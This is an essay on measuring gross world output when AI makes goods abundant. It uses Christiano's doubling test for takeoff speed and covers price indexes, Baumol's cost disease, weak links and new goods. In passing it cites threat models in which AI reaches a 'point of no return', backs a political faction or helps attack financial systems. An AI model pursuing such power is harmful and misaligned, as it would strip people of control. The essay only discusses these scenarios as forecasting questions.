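# Measuring world output when AI makes goods and services abundant

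## The doubling test and how world output is calculated

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the final goods and services that the world produces in a year, calculated by adding up the gross domestic products of all countries in a common currency. It is the usual measure of the size of the world economy, and governments, central banks and investors follow its growth rate closely. In the late 2010s, writers on artificial intelligence also began using GWP to quantify how abruptly AI might transform the world.

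They call the transformation "takeoff". AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by how long they take: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Bostrom did not specify exactly what to time, and AI Impacts says the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

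### Christiano's test

In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), defined slow and fast takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. He expected a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy will finish doubling in size over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise precede a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if output doubles within a single year without an earlier four-year doubling. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce the essay's central passages in a transcript of their argument over it.

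The four-year and one-year intervals must not overlap. If they could, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year span in which output at least doubles, unless the economy was shrinking beforehand.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be a few years of upheaval, and he argued that it means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. He disagreed with the fast-takeoff camp about the time before anyone builds a superintelligent system. On their view, as he described it, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Christiano thought that very powerful AI would come years before incredibly powerful AI, and that the weaker systems would be enough for growth of, say, 50% a year if not 100%. He cared about this because of its strategic consequences. If he was right, the most dangerous systems will arrive in a world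 that is already visibly strange, where governments and the public are alarmed and researchers have had some practice, rather than in one that looks much like 2018. He chose output as an indicator of the rest of the transformation, including large military advantages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of fast takeoff, rejected the description of his side. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says he mainly expects the economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until everybody dies, with no phase of 3,000% growth. He thinks world GDP tends to return to its trend, partly because regulation and institutional reluctance delay new technology. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months. He is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come first if an AI consuming the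 solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. Counting it raises a measurement problem, because it is unclear what prices such "output" would have or who would pay them.

Christiano did not specify which output series his test uses. The passage uses "world output" and then "GDP growth", apparently as synonyms, and gives no price index, base year or method of converting currencies. The best clue is his shorter blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which lists the doublings of world output since the year 0 using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. DeLong published two versions of these estimates. One includes an allowance for new kinds of goods. The other, labelled "ex-Nordhaus", omits it, and Christiano describes it as closer to "how much food could you make?" He used the version without new goods because he trusted it more for comparisons across centuries and thought it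 might bear more directly on explosive growth. He also noted that DeLong prefers the version with new goods, and said he had not checked the numbers carefully. The post is too little to establish a definition of output for the 2018 test, but it suggests that Christiano was interested in productive capacity at least as much as in how well people live.

The looseness matters because Christiano seems to think takeoff has a good chance of falling near the boundary between slow and fast. He originally put about 30% on a fast takeoff by this criterion. A later comment, evidently his, under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises that to 40–50%, with almost all of it on worlds quite close to the boundary. The comment also says that some ways of measuring output will probably give a fast takeoff and other plausible ways a slow one, depending on how one values AI research relative to other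 mental work.

### Doubling times and growth rates

A steady growth rate *g* doubles output in *n* years when (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. The current rate comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which makes national statistics comparable and adds its own forecasts, as Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* explains. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives world growth as 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1%, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. The fastest doubling on Christiano's list took 15 years and ended in 1975.

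| Doubling time | Steady growth per year | Growth over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years (2026 forecast) | 3.1% | 13% |
| 15 years (fastest so far) | 4.7% | 20% |
| 8 years | 9.1% | 41% |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 100% |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 300% |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,500% |

A four-year doubling therefore needs growth to average about six times the present rate. Four successive years of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% growth would double output, and most people who expect a slow takeoff have in mind an accelerating path like this.

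How fast must AI itself grow for the verdict to flip? The comment in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* has a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Take human output to be growing at 3% and set it to 1 in the year when AI catches up:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth on previous year |
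| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | – |
| −3 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 6% |
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 11% |
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 53% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 3.00 | 4.03 | 102% |

Total output rises by a factor of 2.2 in the four years to year 0 and then doubles in the next year, so takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would have grown by only about 26% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff would be fast. The dividing line in this model is AI growth of roughly 3.2-fold a year. Even a "slow" takeoff gives little warning, because economic growth first passes 10% only about two years before the economy starts doubling annually.

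Christiano expects several things to make this take longer. Human and AI work complement each other to some degree, and new computers and large training runs need capital, which grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. He also lists factors that could speed it up, chiefly that a large share of AI labour may go into improving AI. The model implicitly assumes that AI output has the same price as human output. If AI makes its products very cheap, the value of AI output falls while its quantity grows, and the result depends on whether the statistics measure value or quantity.

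### What GDP adds up

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. Suppose a farmer grows wheat without buying any inputs and sells it to a baker for $1. The baker turns it into a loaf and sells the loaf for $3. Sales total $4, but GDP is $3, because the price of the loaf already includes the wheat.

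Statisticians can reach the same figure by adding up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus what it paid other producers for inputs. The farmer adds $1 and the baker adds $3 − $1 = $2, for a total of $3. This also equals the income that the production generates, because whatever a firm does not pay other firms for inputs goes to someone as wages, profit, rent, interest or tax.

The wheat here is intermediate output, which producers use up in making something else. The loaf is final output. The same good can be either, depending on its use, so flour is intermediate when a bakery buys it and final when a household does. Likewise, an AI model's answer is final output when a person pays for it out of curiosity and intermediate when the bakery pays for it to do its accounts. A baker also uses an oven to make bread, but because the oven lasts for years, national accountants treat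 its purchase as investment, which is part of final output. Equipment that consumers never use can therefore add a lot to GDP, which becomes important once machines mostly build and serve other machines.

Total value added, unlike total sales, does not depend on how production is divided among firms. If the farmer and the baker merge, the wheat is no longer sold and total sales drop from $4 to $3, but GDP stays the same. An AI company's revenue can likewise overstate the value it adds. A laboratory that takes in $20 billion and pays $12 billion of it to a cloud provider for computing adds at most $8 billion itself; the cloud provider and its suppliers add the rest. Arguments about takeoff often use AI revenue because it is easier to observe than AI's contribution to GDP. Christiano thinks the largest open question is how much revenue general AI will earn before it becomes transformative,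 and that tens of trillions of dollars would very likely mean a slow takeoff.

### Nominal and real output

Nominal output is GDP at current prices, so it changes when either quantities or prices change. Suppose an economy produces only bread, selling 100 loaves at $3 each in one year and 110 at $6 each in the next. Nominal output rises from $300 to $660, or 120%, but people have only 10% more bread. To remove the price change, statisticians divide nominal output by a price index called the deflator. Here the deflator rises from 1 to 2, so real output in the second year is $660 / 2 = $330, and real growth is 10%.

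A doubling test on nominal output would be useless, because inflation alone could satisfy it. The IMF forecasts global inflation of 4.7% for 2026, according to the Korea Times. Combined with real growth of 3.1%, that implies nominal growth of about 8%. This is approximate because consumer prices and the prices of all output do not move exactly together. At that rate, nominal world output would double in about nine years. With inflation a little over 15%, it would double in four years, even if nobody were better off and some people were worse off.

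Abundance produces the opposite error. Suppose machines raise the bread supply from 100 loaves to 1,000 and the price falls from $3 to 30 cents. Nominal output is $300 in both years, so it shows no growth even though the bakeries make ten times as much bread. Total money spending also depends on policy. If a central bank managed to keep it growing 5% a year, nominal output would by definition grow 5% a year, however much the machines produced. So the test only makes sense for real output.

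If bread is the only good, the deflator is its price. If there are many goods and their prices move together, the choice of index hardly matters. But when some prices collapse and others do not, statisticians must decide how much weight to give each good, and equally defensible weights can give very different growth rates.

### What a doubling might stand for

Even if those choices are made and world output doubles in four years, people may disagree about what has doubled. The online post *What do GDP growth curves really mean* and a comment beneath it differ on what GDP should measure. The post starts from the puzzle that real GDP in the United States has grown only about sixfold since 1960, which seems far too low to someone with a laptop, a smartphone and maps of most of the world in their pocket. The commenter replies that American life expectancy has risen by only 13% over the same period,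 and that this is much closer to what people care about.

**People's welfare** is the most common reading and the one that economists have warned against for longest. Simon Kuznets, the chief architect of the American national accounts, cautioned in 1934 against equating growth in national income with well-being. A small increase in the quantities people buy, valued at current market prices, is worth about as much to them as the same sum in extra income, so one year's real growth can reasonably be said to track that year's gain in material welfare. Over many years, though, the value of an extra dollar changes by an amount that can't be worked out from prices. One example in the discussion under the post is a pill that gives everyone thirty more healthy years. People gain the same thirty years whatever the pill's price, but it adds a great deal to measured output if it starts out very expensive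 and slowly gets cheaper. If it sells for almost nothing from the first day, it adds little and wipes out much of the health-care industry, and measured output might even fall.

**The physical scale of the economy** is how much steel, power, machinery and food it can produce, and how quickly it could expand that capacity. This reading suits questions about military advantage, and it is close to Christiano's reason for using DeLong's series without new goods. Real GDP tracks physical scale only loosely, because an economy can grow through better software and medicine without producing more physical goods. Energy use might be a better measure of scale.

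Christiano's rationale depends most on how fast life changes, since he claimed that people would notice. Output is a useful proxy only if it changes when daily life does and people then react to what they see. Yudkowsky especially doubts that they would react. He points out that during the Covid pandemic, regulators kept working slowly and rich countries stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had their own doses. Output may also fail to track daily life. A boom in data centres that trade mainly with one another could double output while most people's days stayed the same, and a change in how people get their news could upend politics without affecting GDP.

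A more radical complaint is that output is the wrong thing to watch, however it is calculated. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this may well come before growth accelerates. The two may need different AI capabilities and follow them after different delays. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and replacing human workers at a lower cost than their wages, while becoming the power behind a political faction might take a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo cites colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but growth in world output really picked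 up only around 1850. He grants that the analogy is far from perfect and that the order could be reversed. Instead of output, he would watch whether small AI failures give warning before large ones, how varied the leading systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are at the frontier, and how strange the world has become. These are closer to Christiano's underlying concern than GDP is, but they are much harder to settle a bet with, and Kokotajlo accepts that his definition lacks precise criteria. He reports that Christiano, after discussing it with him, still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies and so could spread through the economy before substantially better systems replace them.

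## Price indexes when some prices collapse and others do not

AI is already causing some prices to diverge from the rest. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Nothing similar happened to rent or childcare. If AI causes similar price falls for much of what people buy, the choice of index could determine the result of the doubling test.

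### Spending shares and four index formulas

Over a short interval, real growth is the average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by their shares of spending. That is, *g* = Σ *sᵢgᵢ*, where *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of good *i* and *sᵢ* is its spending share. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a good that takes 20% of spending, so a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to real consumption. Spending shares are sensible weights because people keep buying a good until a little more of it is worth no more to them than its price. Weighting by spending share therefore values each small addition at what it is worth to buyers.

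In practice, statisticians observe prices and quantities only once a quarter or once a year, and spending shares may move a long way between observations. They can use the prices of the first period, those of the second, or a mixture. The table gives the four standard formulas, with *p* for price, *x* for quantity, *s* for spending share, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the two periods.

| Quantity index | Formula | Weights |
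| --- | --- | --- |
| Laspeyres | Σ*p*₀*x*₁ / Σ*p*₀*x*₀ | First-period prices |
| Paasche | Σ*p*₁*x*₁ / Σ*p*₁*x*₀ | Second-period prices |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | Both sets of prices |
| Törnqvist | (*x*₁/*x*₀)^((*s*₀+*s*₁)/2) for each good, all multiplied together | Average of the two periods' spending shares |

Any of these formulas can compare two distant years directly. A chained index instead applies the formula to each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results, so the weights are updated as people's purchases change.

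Deflating nominal output, as in the bread example, amounts to picking one of these formulas. If the deflator tracks the cost of the first period's basket of goods, it is a Laspeyres price index, and dividing nominal growth by it gives the Paasche quantity index.

### Two goods, one of which AI makes abundant

Suppose people spend half their money on advice (legal, medical, educational), which AI can produce, and half on childcare, which it can't. At first they buy one unit of each at $1 per unit. AI then multiplies the quantity of advice by *q*, and its price falls to 1/*q* dollars. The price and quantity of childcare don't change. People still spend $1 on each good, so nominal output stays at $2.

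At the old prices, output rose from 2 to *q* + 1, so the Laspeyres index is (*q* + 1)/2. At the new prices, output rose from 1/*q* + 1 to 2, so the Paasche index is 2*q*/(*q* + 1). The Fisher index is the square root of their product, √*q*. The Törnqvist index is also √*q*, because advice accounts for half of spending in both periods.

| Quantity of advice multiplied by | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher and Törnqvist |
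| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.50 | 1.9998 | 100 |

The Laspeyres index of output doubles when the quantity of advice triples, and the Fisher index doubles when it quadruples. The Paasche index would stay just below 2 even if advice became almost free and unlimited, because the old economy's output, valued at the final prices, is worth slightly more than half as much as the new economy's.

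These differences are large enough to change the verdict of the doubling test. Suppose output was flat until year 0, that the quantity of advice then rose to 1.3, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.5 over four years, and that it jumped fivefold in the fifth year to 17.5:

| Year | Advice | Output at year-0 prices | Chained Fisher | Output at year-5 prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
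| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.87 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 9.25 | 4.18 | 1.89 |

At year-0 prices, output doubles over the first four years and only then doubles within one year, so takeoff counts as slow. The chained Fisher index grows by 87% in the first four years and then more than doubles in the fifth, so takeoff counts as fast. At year-5 prices, output hasn't doubled.

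Some readers of Christiano's essay have objected that a basket index can barely distinguish between moderate and extreme progress. If AI makes half of the basket much cheaper and hardly affects the rest, the rest soon accounts for almost all of the basket's cost, so it makes little difference whether the first half became 10 or 10,000 times cheaper. The table shows this for a fixed-basket deflator, with which output rises by a factor of 1.82 in the first case and 1.9998 in the second. With the Fisher index, however, output rises by factors of 3.16 and 100. So the objection is wrong about a chained Fisher index as long as advice keeps half of spending, which the example simply assumes.

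The starting share matters even more than the formula. If advice took a steady 10% of spending instead of 50%, and statisticians applied the share rule continuously, the quantity of advice would have to rise about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to double output. At a 2% share, it would have to rise by a factor of about a million billion (2⁵⁰).

### Substitution and Baumol's cost disease

How the cheap good's share of spending changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities people buy changes when the ratio of the prices changes by 1%. In the example so far, σ is one, because a tenfold fall in the relative price of advice leads people to buy ten times as much of it. If σ is below one, people buy less than ten times as much, and the share of spending on advice shrinks. If σ is above one, they buy more than ten times as much, and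 the share grows toward the whole budget as the price keeps falling.

For two goods that start with equal shares, the standard way to write this down is

*Y* = [½*A*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*C*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *A* is advice, *C* is childcare and *Y* is "true" output, in the sense that people prefer any combination of goods with a higher *Y*. With σ = 0.5 and childcare fixed at 1, the formula becomes *Y* = 2*q*/(*q* + 1). It can't exceed 2, however cheap advice becomes. (The expression is the same as the Paasche index above, but the price behaves differently. To get people to use ten times as much advice, its price now has to fall a hundredfold.)

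| σ | Output at *q* = 10 | Output at *q* = 10,000 | Ceiling | Advice's share of spending at *q* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 6.98 | 8 | 32% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 100 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 2,550 | none | 76% |

When σ is 0.5, the objection about 10 and 10,000 is correct, and a better index would not remove it. People with ten times as much advice already have nearly all the benefit that advice can give them, and they would rather have more childcare. An index meant to measure how well off people are should therefore barely distinguish a 10-fold increase in advice from a 10,000-fold one. That makes it a bad measure for Christiano's purposes, because an AI industry that can produce 10,000 times as much analysis as before has very different strategic implications from one that can produce 10 times as much.

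Economists call this mechanism Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Four musicians take as long to perform a string quartet now as they did two centuries ago, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Musicians' wages have to keep up with factory wages to keep people in the profession, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people don't want to give up concerts, the slow-growing sector takes a growing share of spending, and its growth rate increasingly determines that of the whole economy. In the example, childcare rises from 50% of spending to 91% by the time advice has grown tenfold.

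Trammell thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply eventually limits GDP in this way before growth rises by more than a factor of ten. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncongested routes for fast travel and the human touch. Ten times today's growth is around 30% a year, enough for a four-year doubling but far short of a one-year doubling. The first half of Christiano's condition could therefore be met without the second ever being met. Trammell also points out that a government could remove some of these limits by banning the goods, for example by forbidding anyone to rent out a beach. Measured growth would then explode even though people would be worse off.

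A chained index follows true output closely only if statisticians update the weights often enough. If σ is 0.5 and the quantity of advice rises tenfold within a year, true output rises by a factor of 1.82. An annual Fisher index gives 2.45 and an annual Törnqvist index gives 1.97, so only the Fisher index would show output doubling in a year. If the same rise were spread evenly over four quarters, a Fisher index with weights updated each quarter would give 1.87. Economists usually treat the Fisher and Törnqvist formulas as interchangeable, and they do give nearly the same results for ordinary price changes. With a 10,000-fold rise in one year, however, the annual Fisher index gives about 71 and the Törnqvist about 10, while true output almost doubles. A change this abrupt is unlikely for half of the economy, but a very fast takeoff would involve changes of roughly this kind.

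### Do the statistics miss technological revolutions?

John Wentworth's essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean* argues that real GDP growth mostly reflects the goods that technology has revolutionised least. In his example, apples and brass each sell 3 units at $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and people buy 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36. Wentworth says that published figures generally use recent prices, so goods that have become very cheap count for almost nothing in them. He supposes that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. At 1960 prices, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. At today's prices, they are worth what the chip costs, and all the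 transistors of 1960 together were worth almost nothing.

Some forecasters argue that since real GDP has grown smoothly through a series of technological upheavals, it will probably do so through AI as well. Wentworth replies that the smoothness comes from how real GDP is calculated. He argues that after a sudden leap in AI, statisticians would value output at post-leap prices, and there would always be something AI hadn't made cheaper, even if it were only paintings by the old masters, so the curve would look smooth however abrupt the leap.

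This is right about series that value every year at the prices of a recent year, and the last column of the five-year table above shows how much growth they can miss. It is much less clearly right about chained series. Wentworth acknowledges that American statisticians have chained GDP since 1996, but he thinks the long-run picture is similar because rapid growth in one sector raises measured growth for only a few years, until the sector's price falls so far that it loses its weight. Whether it loses its weight depends on σ. For apples and brass, a chained Fisher index gives 2.02 and a Törnqvist index gives 1.96, so measured output slightly more or slightly less than doubles, depending on the index. The implied elasticity is about 0.7, and brass keeps a third of spending after a 90% fall in its price. With an elasticity of one, it would have kept half, and a chained index would have continued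 to count further gains in brass at full weight.

A deeper disagreement in the comments on *What do GDP growth curves really mean* is about whether it is a flaw that goods lose weight in real GDP when their prices collapse. One commenter argues that real GDP weights a revolution correctly. If more of a good remains valuable to people, its price falls slowly as its quantity grows, and it keeps its share of spending. If its price and share both collapse, people had little use for more of it. A price fall alone doesn't show that a good is important, since wine made in 2058 has an infinite price until 2058 and an ordinary one afterwards. Another commenter compares using 1960 prices for today's transistors to valuing the avocado harvest at off-season prices. Wentworth accepts most of this as a point about welfare. He replies that he was asking what GDP curves can tell us about the trajectory of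 AI, and that goods whose prices don't fall end up with most of the weight whether or not they deserve it.

His suggested remedy is harder to defend. In a later update he says that GDP at 1960 prices is basically the right measure of how crazy today would look to someone from 1960, and so GDP at today's prices would show how crazy we should expect the future to look. Trammell disagrees, and imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. At $2 a litre, the roughly 1.3 × 10²¹ litres in the oceans would be worth more than ten million times the world's current annual output, but he points out that the economy would not have exploded in any meaningful sense. People near the coast would just have free juice. Or suppose inventors found a very cheap way to make caviar and a car engine that runs on it. A driver who burned a tonne a year, at $2,000 a kilogram, would add $2 million to annual output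 at old prices while making the same journeys as before.

When a good's price collapses, measuring output at old prices is misleading. The old price reflects the good's value as a luxury that few people bought, and the calculation applies that value to quantities nobody would have bought at that price. Old prices might still give a rough signal to someone who only wants to know whether anything has become enormously cheaper. But they can't show whether the change matters to anyone, and a test of whether output has doubled would be very easy to pass at old prices.

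### Weak links in production

Low substitution can also hold back production. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a large set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper. The tasks complement one another, with a σ of 0.3 in the main version of the model, so output depends most on the scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links".

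Jones and Tonetti first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). This formula generalizes the ceiling in the advice example, where *s* and σ were both one half. The software industry is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. They then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output rises by about 18%. It would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5, and more than triple if σ were 0.75.

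Turned around, the formula shows how much of the economy machines must take over, with infinite productivity, before output doubles once:

| σ | Share of the economy needed for one doubling |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 21% |

At a σ of 0.3, a second doubling comes when the automated share reaches 96% and a third at just over 99%, so the gains are concentrated near full automation. The doublings would be far apart if automation took decades to spread through the last fifth of the economy, but if robots automated that fifth in a few years, output could go from modest growth to several doublings in quick succession. That would be close to a fast takeoff under the doubling test.

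The calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves out whatever the replaced workers do next. In the cognitive case, half of all labour (measured by pay) becomes free to do other work. If all of it moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48% instead of 18%, still well short of a doubling. The 2% for software covers only what software does today. AI that writes cheap software for hospitals and farms would also take over some of their tasks, which would make *s* larger.

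The value of σ matters more than either of these points, and there is reasonably good evidence that it is low. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many estimates that favours 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and individual studies that range from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits for σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. They also point out that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as one would expect if σ were below one. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says that people have about 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s on their desks but are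 not 100 million times more productive. It is less certain that computers are a good guide to AI, because a computer needs a person to decide what it should do, and AI agents may increasingly not.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their model, if firms had stopped switching tasks to machines in 1950, total factor productivity (output relative to inputs of labour and capital) in the American private business sector would have grown 87% less by 2023. On this account, growth has come mostly from automating one bottleneck task after another, because better machines for a fixed list of tasks soon stop helping.

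For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary, and the numbers have changed since their January draft, in which σ was 0.5 and the gain from automating cognitive work was 50%.

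They simulate two paths, both of which allow AI to speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, too slow for output to double in four years. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response, reports that growth on Jones's fastest path reaches 13% in 2040. If growth accelerated from there to infinite incomes two decades later, output would almost certainly double in four years well before it first doubled in one, so even the extreme scenario is a slow takeoff. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will happen sooner than Jones considers. I don't see how historical data could settle this, since the dispute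 is over whether AI will be able to do nearly all tasks within fifteen years, and the model bases the pace of automation on the past.

Weak links may make output a poor warning of the risks from AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. Large economic gains have to wait until AI can do the great majority of tasks, but serious harm may require AI to do only one, because damage to a single link can be very costly. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even though infinite productivity at everything software does today would add 2% or less to GDP.

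### What statistical agencies use

The United States uses a chained Fisher index for GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, previously valued output at fixed base-year prices. In 1995 it explained that this made growth "highly sensitive to the arbitrary choice of the base year", a problem that the fall in computer prices had made urgent, according to the comments on *What do GDP growth curves really mean*. Chaining in effect makes every year a base year. The *System of National Accounts*, the international handbook for national accounting, also prefers chained indexes for long series.

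The European Union also chains its indexes, but with Laspeyres links, so statisticians value each year's output at the previous year's prices. China uses fixed base-year prices and changes the base every five years.

These methods normally give similar growth rates, but with advice and childcare they don't. Suppose each good takes half of spending in the starting year, and the quantity of advice then grows 3.5-fold every year while its price falls in proportion. The American method gives growth of 87% a year. Output never doubles within a year, and a four-year doubling is soon complete, so takeoff is slow. The European method gives 125% in the first year, a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, so takeoff is fast. The Chinese method, if the starting year is also the base year, gives the same 125% and then 194% in the second year, because it still values advice at its base-year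 price. Advice would keep gaining weight until the next change of base, when it would lose nearly all of that gain. A figure for world output that combines the published American, European and Chinese growth rates would mix all three methods.

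## New goods and why real growth depends on the path taken

If every statistical agency used the same chained index and updated its weights continuously, the choice between Laspeyres and Fisher would stop mattering, because the formulas converge as the gaps between observations shrink. Measured growth could still mislead, because two economies with exactly the same goods could have very different measured output if they had acquired those goods in a different order. Specialists in index numbers have understood this since the 1970s, but Philip Trammell, an economist who has worked at Stanford University and at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thinks too many other economists have forgotten it. The order matters mainly because of new goods. Trammell argues that, because of them, GDP need not explode even if everyone's prosperity does.

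### When real consumption is a consistent quantity

Real consumption is a consistent quantity if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that at the same prices, someone with ten times the budget buys ten times as much of everything. Such tastes can be represented by a function *U* that ranks bundles of goods, where multiplying every quantity by *k* multiplies *U* by *k*. The formula for true output in the advice and childcare example has this property, since doubling both advice and childcare doubles *Y*.

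Under these conditions, measured growth is exactly the growth of *U*. The proof starts from the share rule,

*g* = Σ *sᵢgᵢ* = Σ *pᵢxᵢgᵢ* / Σ *pⱼxⱼ*.

People buy each good until prices are proportional to marginal utilities, where the marginal utility *Uᵢ* is the gain in *U* from a little more of good *i*. So *Uᵢ* can replace *pᵢ* in the numerator and the denominator, and the factor of proportion cancels:

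*g* = Σ *Uᵢxᵢgᵢ* / Σ *Uⱼxⱼ*.

*xᵢgᵢ* is the speed at which the quantity of good *i* is rising, so the numerator is the speed at which *U* is rising. Differentiating both sides of *U*(*kx*) = *kU*(*x*) with respect to *k* and setting *k* to 1 gives Σ *Uⱼxⱼ* = *U*, so the denominator is *U* itself. Measured growth is therefore the growth rate of *U*.

*U* depends only on what people have now, so the path they took to get there can't affect it, and a higher *U* always means a bundle that people prefer.

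Real tastes don't meet either condition. People differ, and a billionaire spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell gave the example of an economy whose only consumption good is horses, which people ride, milk and skin. Ten horses are better than five, and a consistent index would show twice as much consumption. The index would rise without limit as the number of horses did. But no number of horses gives anyone a life as good as that of a middle-class American today, whose consumption is presumably finite. So no index that doubles when all quantities double can rank both lives correctly.

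### A new good that slows measured growth

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, considers a case with two goods. Everyone's utility is ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is the quantity of an old good and *y* is the quantity of a new one. Each unit of the new good adds 1 to utility. The marginal utility of the old good is 1/*x*, so an extra unit adds less the more people already have.

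At first only the old good exists, and its quantity grows 2% a year. When people have one unit each, a breakthrough automates all production and makes the new good possible. The two goods cost the same to make, and for some years productivity in both grows 30% a year. People already have as much of the old good as they want at that price, so they put all the gains into the new one. Once they have 66 units of it, productivity stops growing in the new good and starts growing 100% a year in the old one.

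| Phase | Quantity of old good | Quantity of new good | Measured growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the breakthrough | rises 2% a year to 1 | none | 2% |
| Both goods improve | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 66 | 30% |
| Only the old good improves | doubles every year | stays at 66 | about 1.5% |

Trammell says the middle phase lasts 14 years. Total output rises from 1 unit to 67 in that phase, which takes 16 years at 30% a year, compounded annually. Fourteen years is correct if the 30% compounds continuously, which is equivalent to about 35% a year.

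In the last phase, the marginal utility of the old good halves whenever its quantity doubles, so its price also halves and its share of spending stays at 1/67. The share rule gives growth of 100%/67, or 1.5%. If the weights are updated continuously and the quantity exactly doubles each year, growth is 1.0%.

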